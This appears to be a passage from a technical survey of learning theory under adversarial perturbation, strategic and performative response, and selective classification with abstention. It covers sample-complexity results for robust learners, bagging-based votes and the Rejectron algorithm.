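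A learner with more examples could identify the distribution, but it would fail on a larger copy of the construction. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine infinitely many copies, one for each sample size, and make the classifiers from each copy vulnerable at all the inputs of the others. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and no finite sample is enough for a proper learner.

The standard theorem still holds here but gives no useful bound. For any m distinct inputs in a copy and any choice of signs for them, some classifier is vulnerable at exactly the inputs with a plus sign. The Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses on these inputs is therefore 1/2. The bound includes twice this complexity, which is 1, the largest possible error rate.

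An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by taking the majority vote of any three different classifiers from one copy. At most one of the three errs at each special point, so the vote is +1 everywhere and an attacker cannot change the prediction.

The construction needs large perturbation sets. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that if every set has at most k points, the worst-case losses have a VC dimension of order at most d log k. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, proves this by counting labellings of the perturbed inputs, much as Ahmadi and colleagues do for families of distributions. Robust empirical risk minimisation then succeeds, but the factor log k can be large. With ten possible values for each of 784 pixels, ln k is about 1,800. Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log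 k.

Some classes avoid the problem even with infinite perturbation sets. For example, an attack does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so robust minimisation works for them. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any class of neural networks used in practice behaves like their counterexample.

### The first improper learner

The same paper gives an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of U. In the realisable case, it runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every subset of the training data with on the order of d examples. It then uses boosting, which builds a vote step by step and gives more weight to the points that the current vote gets wrong. The final vote is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example.

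To show that such a vote also works on new data, the proof counts how many training examples are needed to reconstruct it. If k of the m examples determine a classifier, and the classifier makes no errors under attack on the whole sample, then its adversarial risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k)

Each voter depends on about d examples. The number of voters depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is defined like the VC dimension but with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which suitable inputs produce every possible pattern of outputs. A random selection of about d* voters preserves the majority at every input at once, so k is of order d · d*.

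For linear classifiers d* is of order d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10 this maximum is 2,047, which makes d · d* equal to 20,470. Reaching an adversarial risk of ε takes on the order of (d · d*/ε) ln(d · d*/ε) examples, which in this case is about 5.3 million for ε = 0.05, ignoring the constant factor. The learner also calls the robust minimiser about m^d times.

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose H contains all possible classifiers, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only a constant classifier can then be robust, so the learner just has to choose between two constants. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) describes later work that found a different dimension, based on both H and U, that determines exactly when robust learning is possible.

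### Why a vote is harder to attack

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the factor d* from the sample size. In the realisable case, its learner has adversarial risk of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proved the same rate with a different learner. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all U, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

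Both learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They train many robust empirical risk minimisers on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Montasser draws each training set with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead keep each example independently with probability 1/2, a method they call binomial bagging.

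To see why voting helps, write f_S for the robust minimiser trained on a sample S. The average adversarial risk of a single minimiser is

E_(x,y) E_S max_z 1[f_S(z) ≠ y]

where the maximum is over z in U(x) and 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker sees f_S and can choose a different z for each minimiser. In the counterexample this average stays at 1/4 or more. Montasser bounds a smaller quantity, with the maximum outside the average over samples:

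E_(x,y) max_z P_S(f_S(z) ≠ y)

Now the attacker must choose one z for all the minimisers, and its score is the share of them that misclassify z. The vote fails only if this share is at least one half, so the vote's error is at most twice the average share.

Ordinary learning theory can bound the second quantity. Suppose a rule φ assigns one perturbation φ(x) to each input x before the sample is drawn. In the realisable case, f_S is right at every perturbation of every training example, including φ(x). The functions f(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d. So on a new example, f_S errs at φ(x) with an average probability of order d/m, apart from a logarithmic factor that Montasser's full proof removes. The rule φ can assign each input the perturbation on which the largest share of minimisers err, because that perturbation depends on the data distribution and the training rule but not on any particular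 sample.

An attacker facing the vote is therefore in much the same position as a no-box attacker who knows the hypothesis class but not the weights. Even if the attacker knows every voter's weights, a perturbation tailored to one voter changes only one vote.

This argument assumes a fresh sample for each minimiser, but the learner has only one sample. Montasser handles this by removing one example from a sample of m and attacking the vote trained on the rest. If we make m − 1 draws with replacement from the whole sample, we miss a given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 0.37. Minimisers trained on the example cannot be fooled on it, so the share fooled among those not trained on it is at most e times the share fooled among all minimisers.

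### Counting the examples that the vote misses

Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof of the corresponding step. They take any sample of m examples on which some member of H makes no errors under attack. They remove one example, train a robust minimiser on each of the 2^(m−1) subsets of the rest, and combine the resulting predictors by vote. They then attack the vote on the removed example. They repeat this for each of the m examples and let q be the number of successful attacks. For each success, they record one perturbation z_i that made the vote wrong.

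The first step shows that many subsets produce minimisers with many errors. If the attack on example i succeeds, at least half of the subsets without i give a minimiser that is wrong at z_i. These are at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets of the sample. Averaged over all subsets, the number of recorded points at which a minimiser is wrong is therefore at least q/4, where q is the total number of recorded points. So at least 1/16 of the subsets give minimisers that are wrong at q/5 or more of these points. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/4 even if those minimisers were wrong at all q points.

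The second step shows that no single pattern of errors can occur too often. Since H has VC dimension d, its members can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the recorded points when q ≥ d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But a minimiser trained on example i is always right at z_i. A subset that produces this pattern must leave out every example on which the pattern has an error, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets leave out that many specified examples. Comparing the two counts gives

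2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that q is at most 60d for any sample size and any perturbation sets.

The counterexample illustrates the second step. A classifier that is vulnerable at r of the training examples can be the minimiser only for subsets that omit all r of them. For r = 10, fewer than one subset in a thousand does this, so the classifier has almost no influence on the vote.

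In a random sample, each example is equally likely to be the one removed. The expected adversarial risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For d = 10 this bound is 600/m, so about 12,000 examples are enough to reduce it to 0.05. The 2019 bound, even without its constant factor, requires more than 400 times as many examples if d* is as large as possible. The constant 60 is larger than necessary. For d = 10, the inequality above already fails at q = 350, which lowers the bound on the risk for 12,000 examples to 0.03.

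These figures are averages over training samples, and an unlucky sample could give a worse result. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote from the first t examples for each of many values of t, and take the majority of those votes. The resulting bound has the rate given above, but with an unspecified constant.

### When no member of the class is perfectly robust

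The second step of the counting proof fails in the agnostic case because a robust minimiser may be wrong even on examples it was trained on. Montasser extends his result to this case with a reduction from the 2019 paper, which adds logarithmic factors. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid these factors by keeping the share of votes for each label instead of only the majority. They average these shares over votes trained on anywhere from the first third to the first two thirds of the data, and use the final third to choose the share at which the classifier switches labels.

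Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk of their classifier exceeds R* by at most a constant times

sqrt(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m

The excess shrinks like 1/√m in general and like 1/m when R* is zero, as in ordinary learning.

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning. Their conclusion concerns the worst data distribution for each class, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still require many more examples. Schmidt and co-authors gave an example in 2018 with two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each label. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension, apart from a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because the worst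 distribution for linear classifiers already requires a number of examples proportional to the dimension, even without an attacker.

### How many models the vote needs

Binomial bagging trains a model on every subset, which is impossible for any realistic m. A random selection of subsets also works if the vote shares are accurate at every input the attacker could choose. The dual VC dimension therefore reappears, now in the number of models needed rather than the number of examples.

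| Learner | Examples needed in the realisable case | Calls to the robust minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Robust empirical risk minimisation | No finite number for some classes | 1 |
| Montasser and colleagues | Order (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) | Order m^d |
| Montasser | Order d/ε | Order d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, with sampled subsets | Order d/ε | Order m(d* + log m) |

The table treats δ as a constant. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner needs more calls because it approximates a separate vote for each of the many values of t.

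In ordinary learning, a vote of three models achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proves that in robust learning, the number of calls to the robust minimiser may have to grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For every d and every sample size, he constructs a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner makes fewer than d* calls, then for some class in the family its adversarial risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For example, when d = 10, a learner that makes 2,046 calls can fail regardless of the sample size.

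The proof relies on pairs of inputs that the returned models do not distinguish. Suppose the learner has fewer than d* models. Montasser splits them into two groups and finds two inputs on which every model in one group outputs −1 and every model in the other outputs +1. The robust classifier the learner wants gives the two inputs opposite labels, but each model gives the same output on both, so the models contain no information about which input has which label. The construction has many separate blocks of inputs, each with its own hidden arrangement. A new example almost always comes from a block the learner has not seen, so the learner can do little better than guess.

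This lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the robust minimiser. A learner that uses the structure of the class in other ways may need fewer models. For many natural classes, d* is much smaller than its maximum. The models can also be trained in parallel because none depends on the others.

Some applications need a proper learner, which outputs a single member of H instead of a large vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that proper learning is possible if H has a finite projection number. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers in H, some member of H matches their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. A proper learner then needs on the order of (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. No proper learner can succeed on the counterexample, so its projection number must be infinite.

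### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The learner must know U before training, and the attacker must stay within it. Montasser also considers learners that do not know U but can ask for a successful attack on any classifier and example. Bagging reduces the number of attacks needed to a polynomial in d and d* times the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make by presenting examples one at a time. That dimension is infinite even for thresholds on a line, so the bound is useless for some simple classes.

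Both proofs also rely on exact minimisation. In the realisable case, every voter must be right at every allowed perturbation of its own training examples. Adversarial training with PGD does not guarantee this for a deep network. Without that guarantee, a voter trained on a subset containing the i-th example can be wrong at z_i, and the second step of the counting proof fails.

The required sample sizes are also too large for modern networks. With 50,000 training images, 60d/m is below 1 only if d is at most 833, while a deep network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks in a similar vote to see if this reduces robust overfitting, but they report no experiments.

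### When the attack can change the true label

The results so far compare the classifier's output with the label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, use the true label of the altered input instead. If c(z) is the true label of z, the error-region adversarial risk is

P(f(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x))

The attacker now has to move the input into the region where f is wrong. If no allowed perturbation changes the true label, the two definitions agree.

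The two definitions can disagree sharply when the attack changes the true label. In the earlier threshold example, where the attacker can move each point by 0.1, f_0.5 and f_0.6 both have an adversarial error of 0.20 when judged by the original labels. Under the error-region definition, f_0.5 has no errors for the attacker to reach, so its risk is zero. But f_0.6 is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6, and the attacker can reach that region from anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, so its risk is 0.30.

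A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk, but getting close to perfect can take a very large amount of data. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs, among other cases. If the inputs have p dimensions and the attacker can move each one by a small fraction ρ of its typical length, the learner needs at least 2 to a power of order ρ²p examples. This holds even if the learner only has to bring the adversarial risk below 0.9 about half the time.

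The proof uses two linear classifiers that disagree on a region with probability at most 1/(100m). With probability at least 0.99, none of the m training examples falls in this region, so the learner cannot tell which classifier is the true one. Whatever it outputs, its ordinary error rate is of order 1/m for at least one of the two. In high dimensions, an attacker can reach even such a small region from almost every input.

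For a standard Gaussian, any region with a probability of one in a million lies within distance 7.1 of 99% of inputs. An input with 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, has a typical length of about 388. If a classifier errs on one in a million such inputs, an attacker can therefore usually reach an error by moving the input by less than 2% of that length. If the attacker could move it by 10%, an ordinary error rate of about 10^(−291) would be enough to make 99% of inputs vulnerable.

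This does not contradict the 2026 results, which guarantee only an adversarial risk close to the lowest in the class. For a linear classifier through the origin, the distance from a standard Gaussian input to the boundary is usually around 1 in any number of dimensions. An attacker who can move inputs by 7.1 can therefore push nearly all of them across the boundary. If errors are judged by the original labels, every such classifier has an adversarial risk of almost 1, so any of them is close to the best. In a later version of their paper, *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give this as a reason to prefer the error-region definition when perturbations are large. They accept that small enough changes to an image do not change its true label, and the 2019 paper leaves open how much data such realistic distributions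 require.

Diochnos and colleagues also consider an attacker who can delete a tiny fraction of the training examples before attacking the trained classifier. By deleting every example on which two candidate classifiers disagree, the attacker prevents the learner from telling them apart. The ordinary error rate then stays above a fixed level however many examples there are, and in high dimensions the attacker can reach misclassified points from almost every input.

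## People who respond to the classifier: strategic and performative learning

A loan applicant who studies a bank's scoring rule and adjusts the application changes the bank's data, as an attacker would. But the applicant wants the loan and does not care whether the bank's decision is correct. Drivers who avoid a road because an app predicts heavy traffic do not care about the app's error rate either. In both cases people respond to the model, so the distribution of test examples depends on which model the owner deploys.

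Write D(f) for the distribution of examples after the deployment of f. The performative risk is

PR(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y), with (x, y) drawn from D(f)

Perdomo and co-authors introduced this framework in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Deploying a model may change the inputs, the labels or both. Adversarial risk is the special case in which every input moves to the worst point of its perturbation set. Strategic classification is another special case, in which people spend money or effort to alter their features and get the answer they want, while their true labels stay the same.

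The learner has a sample from D, the distribution before deployment, and must choose f without seeing D(f), the distribution after people respond to f. The sample cannot show how people will respond, so every guarantee needs an assumption about how D(f) depends on f.

### Applicants who want to be accepted

Suppose acceptance is worth α to everyone, and changing one's features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′). A rejected person moves to the cheapest accepted point if it costs at most α, and otherwise stays put. Let U(x) be the set of points that someone at x can reach for at most α. The induced classifier gives the final decision for someone who started at x:

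f^U(x) = 1 if f(x′) = 1 for some x′ in U(x), and 0 otherwise

The function f^U takes the original features as input, and its ordinary risk equals the performative risk of f. Standard learning theory therefore applies to the induced class, which contains f^U for every f in the hypothesis class H. Learning is possible if the induced class has finite VC dimension.

Linear classifiers cause no difficulty when the cost is Euclidean distance. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) explain in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* that everyone who moves goes straight towards the boundary, so the response shifts the boundary by α and the induced class is still the class of linear classifiers. A bank can compensate by raising its threshold. In the earlier threshold example, suppose everyone wants the label 1 and can move up by 0.1. Then f_0.5 accepts everyone from 0.4 upwards and has an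 error of 0.10, but f_0.6 accepts exactly those who started at 0.5 or above and makes no errors. Against an attacker who can move points by 0.1 in either direction, no threshold has an error below 0.20.

Curved boundaries change shape when people respond, because each accepted region grows by α in every direction. No induced classifier can therefore accept only a region smaller than a ball of radius α. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld use this to construct data that some classifier labels perfectly before people respond, but on which no classifier does better than always predicting the more common label after they respond. They place people on a line, with someone who should be rejected just to each side of every person who should be accepted. Any accepted point within reach of the person in the middle is also within reach of at least one neighbour.

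People's responses can also simplify a class. If every classifier in a class accepts all whole numbers on the line and people can move by up to 1, everyone gets accepted. The induced class then has VC dimension 0, however varied the original classifiers were. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no learnable class whose induced class is not learnable, and they conjectured that none exists when the cost is a norm, such as the distance moved.

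### A simple class that becomes unlearnable

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran, Rosenfeld and colleagues, May 2026) disproves the conjecture by constructing a class on the real line that has VC dimension 1, but whose induced class has infinite VC dimension for every distance r > 0 that people can move.

In the simplest version, people can move by up to 1/3, and there is one classifier f_S for each subset S of the numbers 1 to n. Each classifier has its own code x_S, the sum of 10^(−j) over all j in S, and accepts only the points i + x_S with i in S. For n = 2 the class contains four classifiers:

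| S | Code | Accepted points | Person starting at 1⅓ | Person starting at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | None | Rejected | Rejected |
| {1} | 0.1 | 1.1 | Accepted | Rejected |
| {2} | 0.01 | 2.01 | Rejected | Accepted |
| {1, 2} | 0.11 | 1.11 and 2.11 | Accepted | Accepted |

The codes all differ, so no two classifiers accept the same point. The class therefore has VC dimension 1 before anyone moves, for the same reason as the class that Montasser and colleagues used against proper learners.

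Once people move, the small differences between the codes no longer affect who is accepted. Someone who starts at i + 1/3 can reach the accepted point i + x_S if S contains i, and can reach no accepted point otherwise. The induced classifiers therefore label the n starting points in all 2^n ways.

The same points work for any distance from 1/3 to 2/3. To cover every distance and every n, Filmus and colleagues place similar constructions side by side on the line, one for each n and each doubling or halving of the scale. No two classifiers share an accepted point, so the VC dimension of the original class stays at 1.

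The coding idea also comes from Montasser and colleagues, but a majority vote does not help here because the labels are not all +1. The n people can have any combination of labels, and some induced classifier fits each combination. A learner that has seen at most half of these people can only guess the others' labels, whatever kind of classifier it outputs.

### A geometric condition that restores learnability

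The counterexample uses a single class that contains a separate code for every subset of every size. Filmus and colleagues rule this out by requiring one formula to describe the whole class and another to describe which points people can reach. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", and the formula for the class may contain k adjustable real numbers. Linear classifiers on l features qualify with k = l + 1. Neural networks with a fixed architecture and ReLU or sigmoid activations also qualify, as do limits on the Euclidean distance people can move.

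The induced classifier accepts x if there exists a reachable point that f accepts. This condition is another formula of the allowed kind, with the same k adjustable numbers. By a theorem from mathematical logic, the induced class can then label m points in at most C·m^k ways, where C does not depend on m. Since 2^m eventually exceeds C·m^k, the VC dimension is finite. If some induced classifier makes no errors, picking any one that fits the training data achieves an error of ε with a number of examples of order

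(k ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) + K)/ε

The proof does not give a value for K. For formulas that use only polynomials and no quantifiers, Filmus and colleagues bound the VC dimension explicitly, by a multiple of k²l times the logarithm of the formulas' complexity. For a network with a million weights and 784 inputs, k²l alone is about 8 × 10^14, so the bound shows that learning is possible in principle but does not give a useful sample size.

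If the formulas may also use the fractional part of a number, a class of VC dimension 1 can again have an induced class of infinite VC dimension, because a single whole-number parameter can encode arbitrarily many accept-or-reject decisions.

The positive result extends to attackers who look for the worst perturbation, because "there exists a reachable point that f misclassifies" is also a formula of the allowed kind. For networks with a fixed architecture and these activations, the worst-case losses therefore have finite VC dimension under the usual perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues had left open whether practical classes of networks could behave like their counterexample. These networks cannot, because robust empirical risk minimisation succeeds on them with enough data, although the amount needed may be enormous.

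### Labels that respond to the prediction

Deployment can also change the labels. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, use a navigation app as one of their examples. Let the label be +1 for heavy traffic and −1 for a clear road, and let p(x) be the probability of heavy traffic before deployment. After deployment this probability becomes

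a1·p(x) + a2 if f(x) = +1

a3·p(x) + a4 if f(x) = −1

The distribution of inputs stays the same, and the learner knows the four constants. In the traffic example, a prediction of heavy traffic drives people away and multiplies the probability of heavy traffic by a, so a1 = a and a2 = 0. A prediction of a clear road attracts drivers and raises the probability to (1 − b)p(x) + b, so a3 = 1 − b and a4 = b.

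The learner can estimate the performative risk from clean data alone. If f(x) = +1, the model errs when the road turns out to be clear, which has probability 1 − a2 − a1·p(x). If f(x) = −1, it errs with probability a4 + a3·p(x). The learner does not know p(x), but a clean label is +1 with exactly this probability. It can therefore replace p(x) with 1 when the clean label is +1 and with 0 when it is −1, and the expected value stays the same. Each clean example then has one of four scores:

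| Prediction | Clean label +1 | Clean label −1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = +1 | 1 − a2 − a1 | 1 − a2 |
| f(x) = −1 | a4 + a3 | a4 |

The average score over the sample, PR_n(f), is an unbiased estimate of PR(f). Because f(x) and y are each +1 or −1, we can write the score as

α1·f(x) + α2·y + α3·y·f(x) + α4

where α1 = (2 − a1 − 2a2 − a3 − 2a4)/4, α2 = (a3 − a1)/4, α3 = −(a1 + a3)/4 and α4 = (2 − a1 − 2a2 + a3 + 2a4)/4.

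The score is a function of the clean example, so the swapping argument applies. The terms with α2 and α4 do not depend on f and drop out of the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

|PR(f) − PR_n(f)| ≤ 2(|α1| + |α3|) Rad_S(H) + 2((1 + √2)(|α1| + |α3|) + |α2|) sqrt(ln(4/δ)/(2n))

For a = b = 0.5, an example scores 0.5 if the prediction matches the clean label and 1 if it does not. This gives α1 = α2 = 0 and α3 = −0.25, so the factor in front of the Rademacher complexity is 0.5, compared with 1 without a shift. If f is a threshold on a single measurement and the sample has 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.043. At 95% confidence, the whole bound is then 0.039 with the shift and 0.079 without it.

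In this example, the performative risk equals 0.5 plus half the clean error, so a model that makes no errors on clean data is still wrong half the time after deployment. The gap shrinks because deployment halves the effect of the learner's choice on the risk. Kirev and colleagues take the smaller factor to mean that the complexity of H matters less here, but to get within 0.01 of the best performative risk, the learner must still get within 0.02 of the best clean error.

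A low performative risk is not always desirable either. In another example from Kirev and colleagues, a pessimistic diagnosis raises a patient's probability of disease progression from p to (1 − a)p + a. When a is close to 1, predicting progression for everyone is almost always correct, because the prediction itself makes progression almost certain. In a synthetic experiment based on this example, minimising PR_n reached up to 100% accuracy in this way.

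Retraining on the changed labels is a less reliable way to find the best model. In one experiment on credit data, it settled on the same classifier as minimising PR_n. With different constants, it alternated between two classifiers, much like the learner in the threshold example who kept retraining on stored attacks.

### When the shift is only partly known

Suppose the learner knows only an interval for each of the four constants, and the interval lengths add up to ω. If the learner minimises PR_n using the midpoints, its performative risk exceeds the lowest in H by at most ω, plus sampling terms that vanish as n grows. Kirev and colleagues also prove that an excess of order ω is unavoidable, because for any learner, some data distribution and some constants within the intervals make the excess at least ω/4 with probability at least one half.

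The traffic example shows how the proof works. Suppose all roads have the same features and the clean label is a fair coin toss. The learner knows that b = 0.5, but a could be 0.4 or 0.6. Predicting a clear road is wrong with probability 0.75 in either case. Predicting heavy traffic is wrong with probability 1 − a/2, which is 0.80 if a = 0.4 and 0.70 if a = 0.6.

The better prediction therefore depends on a, but the clean data have the same distribution in both cases. Whatever rule the learner follows, it makes the worse prediction at least half the time in one of the two cases. This adds 0.05 to its loss, a quarter of the interval's length. More clean data cannot help, so the learner would have to deploy a model and observe how drivers respond.

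### A bounded response of unknown form

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, do not assume a formula for the response. They assume that it is Lipschitz, which means that similar models deployed in similar populations lead to similar distributions. If T(D, θ) is the distribution after deployment of a model with weights θ, then for some constant c,

W_p(T(D, θ), T(D′, θ′)) ≤ c·W_p(D, D′) + c‖θ − θ′‖

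where W_p is the Wasserstein distance. They also require the loss to be smooth and strongly convex in the weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies this, but deep networks generally do not.

Both the people in the sample and the wider population may respond to the classifier. For example, a navigation company might test its app on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it on their changed behaviour and then release it to the whole Bay Area. The Lipschitz assumption limits how far each group's distribution can move, but not in which direction.

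The two groups may therefore respond in opposite ways. Suppose the app's error rate is 20% before anyone responds, and 10% of the drivers in each group then change their behaviour. In the worst case, every change among the test drivers turns an error into a correct prediction, and the company measures an error rate of 10%. In the wider population, every change turns a correct prediction into an error, and the rate rises to 30%. A larger test would not reduce this difference of 20 percentage points.

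The bound on the performative generalisation gap, which compares the two groups after both have responded, allows for this worst case. Suppose that every model's output changes by at most L_f per unit of distance and the loss by at most L. For p = 1, the gap is at most

(48/√n)(J + L·L_f·diam) + F sqrt(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 2LR

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Here J is Dudley's integral for the class, F is the largest output of any model, diam is the largest distance between two examples, and R limits how far either distribution can move. The last term does not shrink as n grows. It counts R twice because the sample and the population can move in opposite directions.

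After one round of deployment, R is roughly diam times the share of people who respond, so the bound gives little information if most people respond. Over repeated rounds of retraining, R can grow exponentially.

Rodemann and colleagues estimate the population's response rate by m/n, where m is the number of people in the sample whose data changed. Retraining on the changed sample weakens the guarantee, but every round provides more information about the response rate. They therefore recommend deploying the original model and using the later rounds only to estimate how the population will respond.

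### German job seekers

Many public employment services use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets job training, which makes the prediction false if it works. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with records from the German Federal Employment Agency on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. After 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3.0%).

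For a logistic regression refitted to the changed sample, they calculate that the loss on the original population exceeds the loss on the sample by at most about 0.30 nats, with 95% confidence. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and people's response to the classifier for 0.29. A model that assigns everyone a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, so the bound is not vacuous. But given one person who stayed unemployed and one who did not, the models in the study ranked the first higher only 60–65% of the time, and 0.30 nats is probably more than their entire advantage over a constant prediction.

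Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration. They set unknown constants to 1, and the records do not show which changes, if any, were responses to a prediction. The sampling term may also be too small. Its value of 0.01 assumes an exponent of 1/2, but the underlying theorem has an exponent of 1/4 for four-dimensional data like theirs. An exponent of 1/4 would give a sampling term of about 0.2 and a total of about 0.5.

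A simulation with another 41,585 job seekers assigned those with the highest predicted risk to training and assumed that the training always worked. The bound on the performative generalisation gap rose as the share of people in training increased from 1% to 50%, so a job centre that trains more people may have a weaker guarantee for its model.

### Which assumptions a hostile attacker would satisfy

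The strategic model partly fits spammers. Like a loan applicant, a spammer wants a particular answer and can change the input only so far before it stops serving its purpose. But in the model, everyone seeks acceptance, including those who deserve it. If only people below 0.5 move in the threshold example, raising the threshold rejects honest people who do not move. The lowest possible error is then 0.10, compared with 0 when everyone moves.

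The bound for linear label shifts requires the attacker to leave the inputs unchanged and change the labels by a fixed rule, which few attackers would do. If the attacker can choose only the rule's four constants, from intervals that the learner knows, the learner still has a guarantee even if the attacker studies f first. Moving the constants from the midpoints to any other values in the intervals changes the performative risk of every f by at most ω/2, so the learner can compute the bound at the midpoints and add ω/2 to cover any choice the attacker makes.

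A more general theorem by Kirev and colleagues allows changes to both inputs and labels. It assumes that deployment multiplies the probability of each example by at most M, and that this factor depends on the model only through its prediction for that example. The performative risk is then at most M times the clean error. An attacker who finds one misclassified image and sends it repeatedly violates the first assumption, because any single image has almost no probability under D. Loan applicants who all stop exactly at the threshold violate it for the same reason.

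The bound by Rodemann and colleagues already allows the population to move in the worst direction, so it can accommodate hostile intent. However, its Lipschitz assumption is harder to satisfy when the population is hostile. In the earlier cubic-margin example, changing the weight by 0.02 moved the FGM-attacked inputs by 2, so c would have to be at least 100, and no finite c works for weights arbitrarily close to zero. An attacker can also behave normally while the defender measures the response rate and attack only after the full release, making m/n a poor estimate of how the population will respond.

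## Declining or flagging inputs when the attacker chooses the test distribution

The worst-case guarantees in earlier sections need a limit on how far the attacker can move each input. Some guarantees hold without this limit if the classifier may decline to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved the first such guarantees for general classes of finite VC dimension in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Similar mathematics applies to backdoors, where an attacker has altered the model itself and the defender must flag the input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

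### Why the learner must be able to decline

Suppose a learner has n labelled examples from the data distribution P and must then classify inputs from an arbitrary attack distribution Q. The correct labels come from an unknown function f in a class of VC dimension d, and the attack does not change f. If the learner must label every input, its error under Q has no useful bound. When P puts all its weight on one input, the training labels give no information about any other input. Even when P covers many inputs, the attacker can repeat one that the trained classifier h misclassifies.

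Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner output a set S of inputs it will answer, along with h. An error is an input from Q that lies in S and that h misclassifies. Declining everything would avoid all errors, so the learner must also decline few inputs from P. The second requirement concerns P because, as *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains, nobody can guarantee a low rate of declining on Q, which may have nothing in common with P. The share declined under Q is at most the share declined under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

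The learner also needs to see unlabelled inputs from Q. Suppose f is 1 on an unknown interval of the line and 0 elsewhere, and all 10,000 training examples have label 0. The interval must lie in one of the 10,001 gaps between and beyond the training inputs, but the learner cannot tell which. If it answers 0 in that gap, the attacker can make every answer wrong by sending only inputs from the interval. If it declines in every gap, it declines almost everything.

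With 10,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can decline to answer in every gap that contains more than 100 of them and answer 0 everywhere else. It then makes at most 100 errors on these inputs, because the whole interval lies in one gap. At most 99 gaps can contain more than 100 test inputs. If P is continuous, these gaps together typically contain less than 6% of P's probability, even when the attacker picks the widest ones.

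### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It takes n labelled examples, n unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε:

1. Choose a classifier h in the class that makes no training errors, and let S contain every input.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on all training examples, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
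3. If those disagreements make up more than a share ε of all test inputs, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true function f is always a candidate for c, since it agrees with h on the training examples. If h answered and misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, f would meet the condition in step 3 and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, the error is at most ε, whatever the test inputs are.

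To bound the share of inputs from P that the learner declines, note that each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The declined region depends only on h and the classifiers from those rounds, and it never contains a training example. A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of such regions on 2n inputs. By a union bound, a region that misses n inputs from P is unlikely to contain many of another n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share declined is at most

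(1/n)((2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

Setting ε to sqrt(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n limits both rates to ε. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, ε is 5.9%. If the learner lowers ε to 1%, the bound on the share of inputs declined rises to 35%. For linear classifiers on 784 inputs, limiting both rates to 5% would take about 16 million labelled examples and as many test inputs.

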